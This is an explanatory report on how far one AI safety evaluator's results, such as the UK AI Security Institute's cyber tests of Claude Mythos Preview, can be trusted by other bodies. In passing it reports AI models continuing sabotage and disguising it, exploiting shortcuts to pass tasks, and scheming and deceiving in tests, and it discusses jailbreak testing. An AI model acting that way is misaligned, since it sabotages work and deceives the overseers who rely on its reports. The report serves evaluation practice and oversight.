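# When one evaluator's safety results on an AI model can be trusted by another

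## What it means to rely on another evaluator's result

AI safety evaluations test a model for dangerous capabilities, for misbehaviour, or for holes in the measures that stop people from misusing it. Evaluators include the companies that build the models, government institutes and independent organisations. The people who have to act on a result have often run no test themselves. A regulator reads a company's figures, one country's institute reads another's, and a power company reads whatever results are available to it. A receiving body is an institution that must decide how far to rely on a result it did not produce.

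In a hypothetical case set in April 2026, an energy ministry asks a national institute whether the ministry can tell grid operators that Claude Mythos Preview cannot attack their control systems. It needs an answer by Friday. The American company Anthropic has just announced the model, which has strong hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested it in a real evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network with operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines). The national institute can pass on AISI's result, or it can try to get access to the model and test it again.

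AISI had warned against the ministry's reading because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the range, which made its failure poor evidence about operational technology. Then in May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An institute that had told the ministry "the model cannot do this" would have been wrong within weeks, even though AISI had reported nothing false.

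### Three kinds of evaluation, and who runs them

Cooling Tower is part of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it tries. In the same British report, Mythos Preview did succeed at "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

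A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do, whether or not anyone asked for it. AISI also ran one on Mythos Preview to look for sabotage. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model did not start sabotaging work unprompted. When the testers placed it in a task where the earlier reasoning and actions already leaned towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise what it was doing.

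Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a capable model from giving harmful help to users who seek it, and a safeguards evaluation tests whether they work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

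Readers who confuse these kinds of result make serious mistakes. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the model solved AISI's hardest simulated network, "Zero Energy", in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not describe the model in public use. The converse mistake is to take a high refusal rate as evidence that a model lacks the skill. That rate would give no reassurance if someone stole the model and removed its refusals.

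Developers run all three kinds on their own models. AISI, founded in 2023, is part of the British science ministry. Bloomberg, as cited in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntarily giving both institutes access to its systems at several stages of development. The EU AI Office is both an evaluator and a regulator. It can request information from model providers and impose sanctions, as *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 overview on the OECD's AI site, explains. Britain, the US and the EU all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members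 have run some tests jointly.

Outside government, METR is a research non-profit best known for measuring the length of software tasks that a model can complete alone. According to TIME, its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, focuses on deceptive behaviour.

### Why nobody can repeat every test

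The institute often cannot settle its doubts about another evaluator's result by rerunning the test, most obviously when it cannot get the model. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred non-US nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered even foreign staff at American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them.

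AISI ran into the same problem in September. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the institute, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only the US would review frontier AI. Later that month, Stan reports, it emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The US has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed by Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). For a while, though, the best-funded institute of its kind had no early access to a leading model. Smaller bodies have less leverage. The EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, got access to Mythos 5 only after Brussels negotiated for it (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after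 Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

Evaluators who get access to a model are short of time and money. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they sometimes get days with a model instead of the weeks they once had, and that they often share one connection whose usage caps rule out large tests. Harder tests also cost more. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp said that for a harder version of one popular cyber benchmark, his team would have to buy unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

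Secrecy can also make it hard to repeat another evaluator's test. An exact repeat requires the original prompts, the scoring rules and a near-identical version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that companies sometimes cannot share these safely. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible but would still withhold test material on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the United States, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

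So receiving bodies have to choose which results to retest. The Frontier Model Forum's report says that outside assessors more commonly re-run only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to start with the decision at stake and ask what finding would change it. On that advice, our invented institute has a good case for retesting, if it can get the model, because the ministry's message to grid operators depends on a single failed test.

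### A result is a claim plus its conditions

The institute would be relying on a more specific result than "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower." The full result is roughly that *this snapshot of the model, in this scaffold, with this budget and under this scoring rule, succeeded in k of n attempts*. A snapshot is the model's weights as saved at one point in training. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it over many steps. The budget is usually a cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

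AISI's May post states a result together with its conditions. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes AISI's own setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that resemble the ones in its test suite. Without any one of these conditions, the number would mean something different. AISI keeps the token cap low so that it can compare models over the years, and says that this understates what they can do. Its simulated networks allow up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many. The 16-minute figure therefore depends on a cap that AISI chose and should not be quoted as the limit of the model's ability.

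Which version of the model was tested matters just as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, traced part of a public quarrel over Mythos Preview to the existence of two versions. People who thought the model was barely better than its rival GPT-5.5 had been looking at scores from the early version, which was in fact only barely better.

The conditions a result depends on also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings should come with explicit assumptions and validity conditions, and should lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. Under such a rule, the April result on Cooling Tower would have lapsed the day the newer version appeared.

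### Accepting the data, the conclusion or the decision

"Relying on" a result can mean at least three things, and they call for different amounts of trust.

The institute might accept only the raw data, meaning that these runs took place on this model with these outcomes. It would then need to trust that the evaluator kept honest and competent records. This is a modest demand but not a trivial one. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its report that outsiders who re-run a test often find coding errors, biased scoring or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. The amount that must be taken on trust also varies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception, which nobody can yet do in practice.

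To accept the evaluator's conclusion, the institute must also agree that the test measures what the conclusion claims it measures. For example, in capture-the-flag exercises a model hunts for hidden strings in a vulnerable system, and the institute must judge whether this measures the ability to attack a real company or puzzle-solving. A methodology review addresses such questions without running the test, and OpenAI has asked outside experts for these reviews alongside independent tests. But a reviewer who never runs the test will miss a bug in it, so a sound method does not make up for unreliable data.

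A decision needs all of that and also a judgement about what risk is acceptable, to whom, and under which law. Suppose British officials read AISI's findings and told power companies that nothing urgent was required. A country with older and less protected control systems could accept all of AISI's numbers and its interpretation of them, and still be right to advise its own operators differently. Evaluators themselves have been wary of making this judgement. In an older post on third-party testing, AISI judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

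In April, the ministry asked for a decision, but AISI had supplied data and a conclusion much narrower than the ministry wanted.

### Successes carry over better than failures

Cooling Tower presents another difficulty, which would remain even if the report were perfect and the model never changed. Its result was a failure to do something, which evaluators call a null result.

When a model breaks into a test network in a sound test, the evaluator has shown that at least one way of running the model leads to a break-in. That remains true even if the model fails to break in at another laboratory. When the model does not break in, the evaluator has shown only that the ways the evaluator tried did not work. The ministry wants the much stronger assurance that no way of running the model would work for anyone who might get hold of it, but no evaluator tries every way.

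Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, so an evaluator who makes ten attempts will probably report that the model cannot do the task. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> chance, or over 99%, of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

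Bad luck can affect a result even when the test conditions are fixed. A bigger budget, better tools or cleverer prompting can also raise the success rate itself, so results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. AISI expected Mythos Preview's scores to keep rising past the 100-million-token budget.

Two later results show why a null result should not be generalized beyond the conditions tested. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but that its attacks did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". In December, AISI announced that the same model and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved Zero Energy, a network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. The findings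 are compatible because the targets differed and a setup error had given the models extra starting access in AISI's test. But anyone who had shortened Irregular's finding to "it cannot attack well-defended networks" would have had to retract that, while Irregular's finding about what the model *could* do needed no revision.

A successful attack in a test is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the model can attack similar targets. AISI's test networks in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems and left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

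The pattern reverses for safeguards, where a failure is the result that another evaluator can rely on. A single working jailbreak proves that the safeguard can be beaten, whoever found it, at least until the developer changes something. A finding of "no break found" depends on how long the testers tried and how good they were. OpenAI's 91.5% is a refusal rate on OpenAI's own collection of attacks, and a determined attacker will not stick to that collection. In both cases, the reassuring result is hard for another evaluator to rely on, though it is usually the one a receiving body hopes to use.

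Behaviour doesn't fit either pattern neatly. One act of sabotage proves that the model will sometimes sabotage, but the receiving body mostly needs to know how often and in what circumstances. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the answer depended on how the testers set up the scenario.

This suggests that an institute with a few days to spare should first read the report for its test conditions, since without them it can check very little else. It should then find out whether the snapshot in the report is the model it is worried about. If the result is null, the institute should next establish how hard the evaluator tried. If the result is a success, it should ask whether the model had seen the answers or cheated. For a result about behaviour, it should also ask how the evaluator judged the behaviour and whether the model knew it was being watched. It should then consider the evaluators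 themselves and how free they were to report what they found, followed by any conflicting result from another evaluator. Laboratories in older fields have standing agreements that spare them much of this work, and AI evaluators could in principle build their own.

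## What an evaluation report must state before it can be used

The institute with the Friday deadline can't check AISI's result on Cooling Tower until it learns from the report what AISI did. Evaluators now have at least four sets of guidance on what a report should include, and a receiving body can use the same guidance to see what is missing.

The *Best Practice* published in July 2026 by the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the broadest official backing. It is for outside evaluators and builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of CAISI. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and in early December it still listed no final version. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation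 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

Of the other two, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower. It is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological weapons skills, with 28 criteria that readers can use to grade a developer's report. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) is less neutral, because it gives a developer's view of what outside testers should report. OpenAI has an interest in how those reports turn out, though following much of its advice would make its models look more capable, and so more dangerous.

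### The facts that later checks need

Together, these documents list eleven facts that a report should state about how the evaluator ran the test. Omitting any one of them can lead the reader to make a specific mistake.

| The report should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot and provider | The reader applies the score to a different model. Two providers can also serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights. |
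| Safeguards on or off | A refusal looks like an inability. |
| Scaffold and tools | The model fails because its software lost track of earlier steps, and the reader blames the model. |
| Prompts | A confusing instruction causes a failure that a clearer one would have avoided. |
| Sampling settings (how much randomness goes into each word choice) | Someone who repeats the test gets a different score and cannot tell why. |
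| Reasoning effort | The reader takes a score from a cheap, quick setting for the model's best. |
| Token budget | The reader takes a spending limit for a limit of ability. |
| Attempts per task | One success in one try looks the same as one success in fifty. |
| Scoring rule | Two evaluators report different numbers for identical performance. |
| Uncertainty | A lucky run looks like a real difference between models. |
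| Failures found in the logs | Cheating, broken tasks and refusals stay hidden inside the average. |

The scoring rule can change a model's score considerably. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task, and the evaluator lets it try every task five times. If the score is the average over all attempts, the model gets 20%. If one success in five tries is enough, a rule called pass@5, it gets 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. If it has to succeed at least three times, it gets about 6%. All three scores are accurate, but the 67% is more relevant to an attacker who can retry freely, and the 6% to a company that wants to rely on the model. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider reporting the expected cost of one successful solve, since a low success rate can still matter if attempts are cheap.

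Readers often can't make up for a missing fact by assuming the worst, because they can't tell how large the error is or even whether the score is too high or too low. When AISI raised the token budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%, which nobody could have predicted from the lower score. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them, although safeguards should in theory only lower scores on dangerous tasks. This was possibly because the training that removed the model's refusals had also damaged the model.

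An evaluation report should give a confidence interval for its score and explain how the evaluator calculated it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal ministry for innovation and industry (ISED), the Canadian AI safety institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. The interval shows how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. It does not account for a bad prompt or a token limit that is too low, either of which can push the score far outside the interval. In AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to argue that a more explicit statistical model often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

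Reviewing the logs can change a result more than any of this. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the runs and found that the model had succeeded in some of them by exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Readers rarely get the full logs, but the report can at least state how many runs the reviewers threw out and why.

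### Where the guidance agrees and where it stops

The guidance is consistent on the basics, which is unsurprising because the Network drew heavily on NIST. It is also consistent in calling for evaluators to say what a test is for. The Network wants them to decide this before running any tests. McCaslin and colleagues want the report to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluator chose those scores in advance. OpenAI asks whether the test estimates a capability, probes safeguards or compares models, because each purpose calls for a different setup.

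OpenAI's list of what a report should contain omits statistical uncertainty and sampling settings. The STREAM checklist omits cheating, which was perhaps a smaller worry in the question-and-answer tests it covers. A report can therefore satisfy either list and still lack facts that a receiving body needs.

The Network's document has larger gaps. It covers automated capability tests, which software or another model grades, and is for evaluators who use existing tests. It omits the interpretation of results, agentic evaluations (in which a model uses tools over many steps), red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, behaviour evaluations, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. The Network says many of the document's practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

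Because of those exclusions, the most official guidance does not cover some of the results that receiving bodies are now getting. Cooling Tower is an agentic evaluation, AISI's sabotage test on Mythos Preview is a behaviour evaluation, and OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate comes from a test of safeguards.

Other documents fill some of these gaps. NIST's draft also covers agents and has a section on analysing and reporting results. OpenAI's playbook is mostly about agents and includes advice on attacking safeguards. STREAM is the most demanding on interpretation. Evaluators following it should report notable disagreements about what the results mean and say what evidence would overturn their conclusions. In November 2026, NIST opened a draft guide on uplift studies for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). "SI" is the US government's abbreviation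 for super intelligence. Guidance is still weakest on behaviour evaluations. The Network leaves them for possible later work, and OpenAI says only that they need more research.

McCaslin and colleagues state that a developer could meet their reporting standard in full with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as the report gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. Once a report is complete, the institute should therefore check the evaluation for flaws before using its results.

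### How much published results leave out

Few published results come close to meeting the guidance. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) developed a reporting framework from 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviews with 12 people who build, run or use evaluations. They then built a tool that collects public results in one format and flags missing information, and ran it on about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

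The tool examined each combination of model, benchmark and metric, such as one model's accuracy on one maths test. In 96.5% of these combinations, the record lacked at least one field needed to reproduce the result. These fields are mostly basic settings such as the prompt template, the output limit and the reasoning setting. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers 0.0%.

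Even the name of a test can be ambiguous. In one of the study's examples, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in a larger family.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had no other result to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

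The 51.9% covers only the small minority of results that more than one organisation reported, and evaluators may be keener to repeat results that already look doubtful, so it does not show that half of all results are wrong. The 96.5% may also be somewhat too high, because the tool reads shared repositories and would miss a setting that appears only in an original report. The collection includes general benchmarks for maths and coding, so the figures may not hold for safety tests. Even allowing generously for these limits, a receiving body that finds two conflicting results will usually lack the settings it needs to find out why they conflict.

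### When the evaluator withholds the tasks

Evaluators leave some details out of their reports on purpose. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may contain detailed questions about how to build one, along with the correct answers. Attackers could use a full account of a successful jailbreak to repeat it. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because the tasks may end up in the training data of later models.

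The Canadian institute recommends selective disclosure. ISED presumes openness and asks every evaluator to state at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. Evaluators may withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods and part of any test set that could leak into training data. If they withhold a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps add some invented examples. How much they reveal should depend on the audience. The public gets the least detail, trusted bodies such as governments can get more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full findings to fix their models.

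This is a sensible default, and it does not excuse evaluators who hide their methods. For example, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House withheld its framework, including the testing metrics. A foreign institute told only that a model had done well under that framework would not know what the testers had measured.

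Selective disclosure works less well when the tasks are flawed. Answer keys contain errors, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that strict grading can mark down a correct answer for using different units. A description of how the evaluator built the dataset will not reveal these problems, so someone independent has to read the tasks.

Institutes can do some of this for each other in private. The Canadian proposal would let evaluators send jailbreak methods securely to developers and to government bodies such as the Network's members. They could also share dangerous datasets in limited cases, with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. But the proposal would not give anyone a right to see anything, and an institute outside the Network may have no obvious way to ask. Governments can also disagree over access, as when the White House asked for new models to be kept from AISI.

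McCaslin and colleagues propose that when details are too sensitive to publish, the evaluator show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement about them in the report. Anyone using the report then relies on two institutions instead of one, which is an improvement only if the independent body examined the part that is in doubt. For example, if the answer key may be faulty, a statement that the evaluator tried hard to bring out the model's abilities does not help.

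A neutral body could also keep the tasks and do the scoring itself. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data their developers have not seen and scores them all by the same metrics (Defense One, 2026). It is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet cover cyberattacks or weapons.

A receiving body that may see the conclusion but not the tasks can still ask for most of the facts in the table, because they would tell an attacker very little. An evaluator who withholds the snapshot, the token cap or the number of attempts on security grounds should have to explain why. Prompts and jailbreak methods are different because they could help an attacker. The receiving body can also ask how many tasks there were, who wrote them, who checked the answers and how human experts scored, and it can request a sample task with the dangerous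 parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues expect this sort of detail even from reports on weapons tests. If the receiving body belongs to the Network, it can ask to read some of the tasks under controls. Otherwise it can ask a member to read them on its behalf and to say exactly what the member checked.

How far to rely on the conclusion then depends on whether the model succeeded or failed. Broken tasks and faulty answer keys mostly make a model look less capable than it is, so a failure on tasks that no outsider has read is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. A success on such tasks may also be spurious, if the model found a shortcut. But a ministry will usually lose less by taking precautions after a false success than by relaxing them after a false failure. If the evaluator won't release even the test conditions, the institute can report the conclusion to the ministry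 and attribute it to the evaluator, but shouldn't adopt it as its own.

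## Whether the model tested is the model in question

The ministry asked about Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI reported its April result under that name. But Anthropic used the name for more than one snapshot, so even if AISI's report is complete, the institute has to find out whether the model AISI tested is the one grid operators might face.

### What one name can cover

Developers keep training a model after naming it, and customers use it with different settings and through different companies' servers. Seven things can differ under the same model name.

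| What can differ | Which way it can move a result |
|---|---|
| Training snapshot | Later snapshots usually score higher on capability. Behaviour can get better or worse. |
| Later fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) | Raises scores in the subject trained on, sometimes at the expense of others. Training to refuse lowers scores on dangerous tasks. |
| Numerical precision | Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, tends to lower scores, from imperceptibly to badly. |
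| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | Either way. It can forbid a task, or supply the hint that makes the task easy. |
| Safeguards | Usually lower scores on dangerous tasks, without removing the underlying skill. |
| Reasoning setting | More reasoning usually raises scores and costs more. |
| Hosting provider | Usually lowers scores if it differs at all, for example through a shorter limit on how much text the model can take in. Extra tools can raise them. |

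A difference in reasoning settings led to a correction in September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing software attacks had changed from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The 5.5% is the relevant score for judging the risk from criminals with ordinary accounts, while the 11.5% is relevant to theft of the weights or to what the model does inside OpenAI.

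The scaffold isn't part of the model, but evaluators report its effects under the model's name too. Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard one.

### Scores that belonged to another version

The best-documented mismatch concerns OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested a preview of the model in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

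Both tests used the same semi-private set of puzzles, so different questions probably don't explain the drop. Computing power explains some of it. Every tier of the released model used less computing than the preview had, according to an ARC Prize statement that BusinessGhana reprinted. The preview gained about 12 points from a 172-fold increase in computing, and the released model gained 12 points just by going from low to medium, which suggests that extra computing matters most when there is little of it. Missing answers may also account for a few points of the drop. At medium, o3 returned only 93 of 100 results and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, so the score could not have been above 60% even if all seven had been right.

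The remaining gap has several possible causes, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and was tuned for chat and products. It also told ARC Prize that the preview was trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model was not directly trained on it.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that in April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, measured the released model at about 10%. The question set had also changed, from 180 problems to 290, but the new questions are unlikely to account for the whole drop. If the larger set kept all the old problems, a model that solved 25% of those (45 problems) and none of the new ones would still have scored about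 15.5%.

Differences in computing power and scaffolding are more likely explanations, because OpenAI's announcement also included a lower score. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out that the o3 and o3-mini announcements each gave one figure of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher figures, and Glazer suggested very large amounts of computing power, tools or majority voting over many answers. The lower December figure is about what Epoch measured in April. So someone who saw 25% fall to 10% and concluded that OpenAI had released a model much worse at math would have been comparing the wrong scores. The ARC-AGI results would have better supported the conclusion that the released model was weaker.

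Question sets also need version numbers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records an update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A score from May 2026 and one from July therefore come from different tests, even if the model is the same.

In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. It ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the leaderboard later added it. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Forlini recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" benchmark results.

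The version tested can also behave worse than the one released. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. Anthropic blamed this partly on the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful system prompts, said it had since mitigated the problem, and was confident that the final model did not deceive as much. Apollo's finding is sound for the early snapshot, but the reassurance about the released model came from Anthropic, its developer.

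In 2026, the name Mythos Preview covered two snapshots of the model. In AISI's tests, the newer one finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April about seven months ahead of trend. GPT-5.5, which performed close to the early version, was two to three months ahead. This suggests that the two snapshots were about four months of ordinary progress apart, although the margins of error are wide.

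The runs on the simulated network could not have shown this alone, because two identical models tested ten times each will quite often differ by three successes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety report that accompanies a release) reports that the model finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. A few weeks later, AISI reported 3 of 10 and did not explain the change. The difference could come from testing different snapshots of the model or from chance.

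### How to check identity

The easiest check is to ask the evaluator, who should be able to give the snapshot's identifier, the dates of access and whatever the developer said about how the snapshot related to the release. For example, METR (2026) states that it had both the final checkpoint (another word for snapshot) and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that the British and American institutes received a "representative launch checkpoint". This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI decided what counted as representative.

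If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, a receiving body can check whether it has the same weights the evaluator tested. It runs the weight files through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and compares the result with the string in the evaluator's report. If even one weight differs slightly, the strings will almost certainly differ too. A match therefore shows that the weights are the same, but not that the system prompt, the filters or the software running the model are. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. And a hash of the public files can't show which files a hosting company has loaded.

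When a model sits behind an interface, outsiders see only its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that these vary somewhat even when the user turns the sampling randomness down to zero. One changed answer therefore proves little. The checker has to send the same reference prompts many times to a trusted copy and to the service, and then test whether the two collections of answers come from the same distribution. One statistic for this, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

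MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is an average, and k scores how alike two answers are. If the models are the same, answers from different sources are as alike as answers from one source, and the result is close to zero. To decide how large a result is suspicious, the checker randomly shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates the result each time. If the original result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

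In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test of this kind on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers from a different distribution than Meta's published weights. With about ten samples per prompt, the test's median power was 77%, so it would typically miss a real difference nearly a quarter of the time.

More samples help with that, but not with rare differences. If a service behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000, a checker with 1,000 varied prompts has about a 10% chance of including a prompt that reveals the difference. A dishonest provider could also recognise the reference prompts and send them to the genuine model. And a detected difference may be harmless, since a new system prompt would also trigger the test.

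A more basic problem with closed models is that only the developer has the trusted copy. The evaluator can get round this by saving a large batch of the model's answers to secret, harmless prompts on the day of the test. Our institute could then send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. If the evaluator doesn't save a batch, that snapshot of the model may be gone by the time anyone asks. A cruder alternative, which the Network recommends for catching faulty hosting, is to run a few tasks and compare the scores with the developer's. This will detect a badly broken copy but not a subtly different one.

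Attestation by secure hardware could close some of these gaps. A protected area of the chip calculates a hash of the code and weights it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The receiving body checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the evaluation, without seeing the weights. This works only if the evaluator recorded a hash during the evaluation and the hash covers everything that matters. A filter or system prompt on another server could change without changing the hash. Attestation also shows only what one machine was running, and it requires trust in the manufacturer and in the chip's resistance to tampering.

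Outsiders rarely have strong evidence of which model was tested. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026) complains that no outsider can confirm that an audited system is the one they are using. Tang contrasts this with proprietary operating systems, where reproducible builds let people check each component against a hash. Until AI developers offer something similar, an organisation relying on a result about a closed model is mostly trusting the developer's word about which model was tested.

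### When a result carries over to a changed model

If the check shows that the models differ, the old result may still be useful. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rule for deciding. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time, if three conditions hold:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
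- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The provider must also know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk.

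Assessing one risk at a time is sensible, because an update that improves a model's chemistry may leave its hacking unchanged. The benchmark condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. Epoch AI notes that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, meaning that both models were close to the top score. Equal scores on such a test would have hidden a large difference in skill. Before accepting a claim of similarity, the institute should check that a better model could still score higher on the benchmark.

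The third condition depends on what the provider knows, and an outside body knows much less. The institute can use the same three questions, but it will usually need the developer to answer the last one.

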